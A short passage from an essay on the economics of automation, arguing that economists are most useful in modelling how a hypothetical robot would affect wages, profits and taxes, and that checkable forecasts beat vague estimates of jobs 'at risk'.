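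Economists are much more useful on what would happen if such a robot existed. They can work out how it would affect wages at a given cost, who would receive the profits, and which taxes would discourage people from building more robots. They still disagree on some points, but they can trace the disagreement to particular assumptions, such as how easily robots replace people or how fast savings grow. A forecast that robots will clean hotel rooms for $10 an hour by 2031 is also more useful than another estimate of jobs "at risk", because anyone can check it in 2031.
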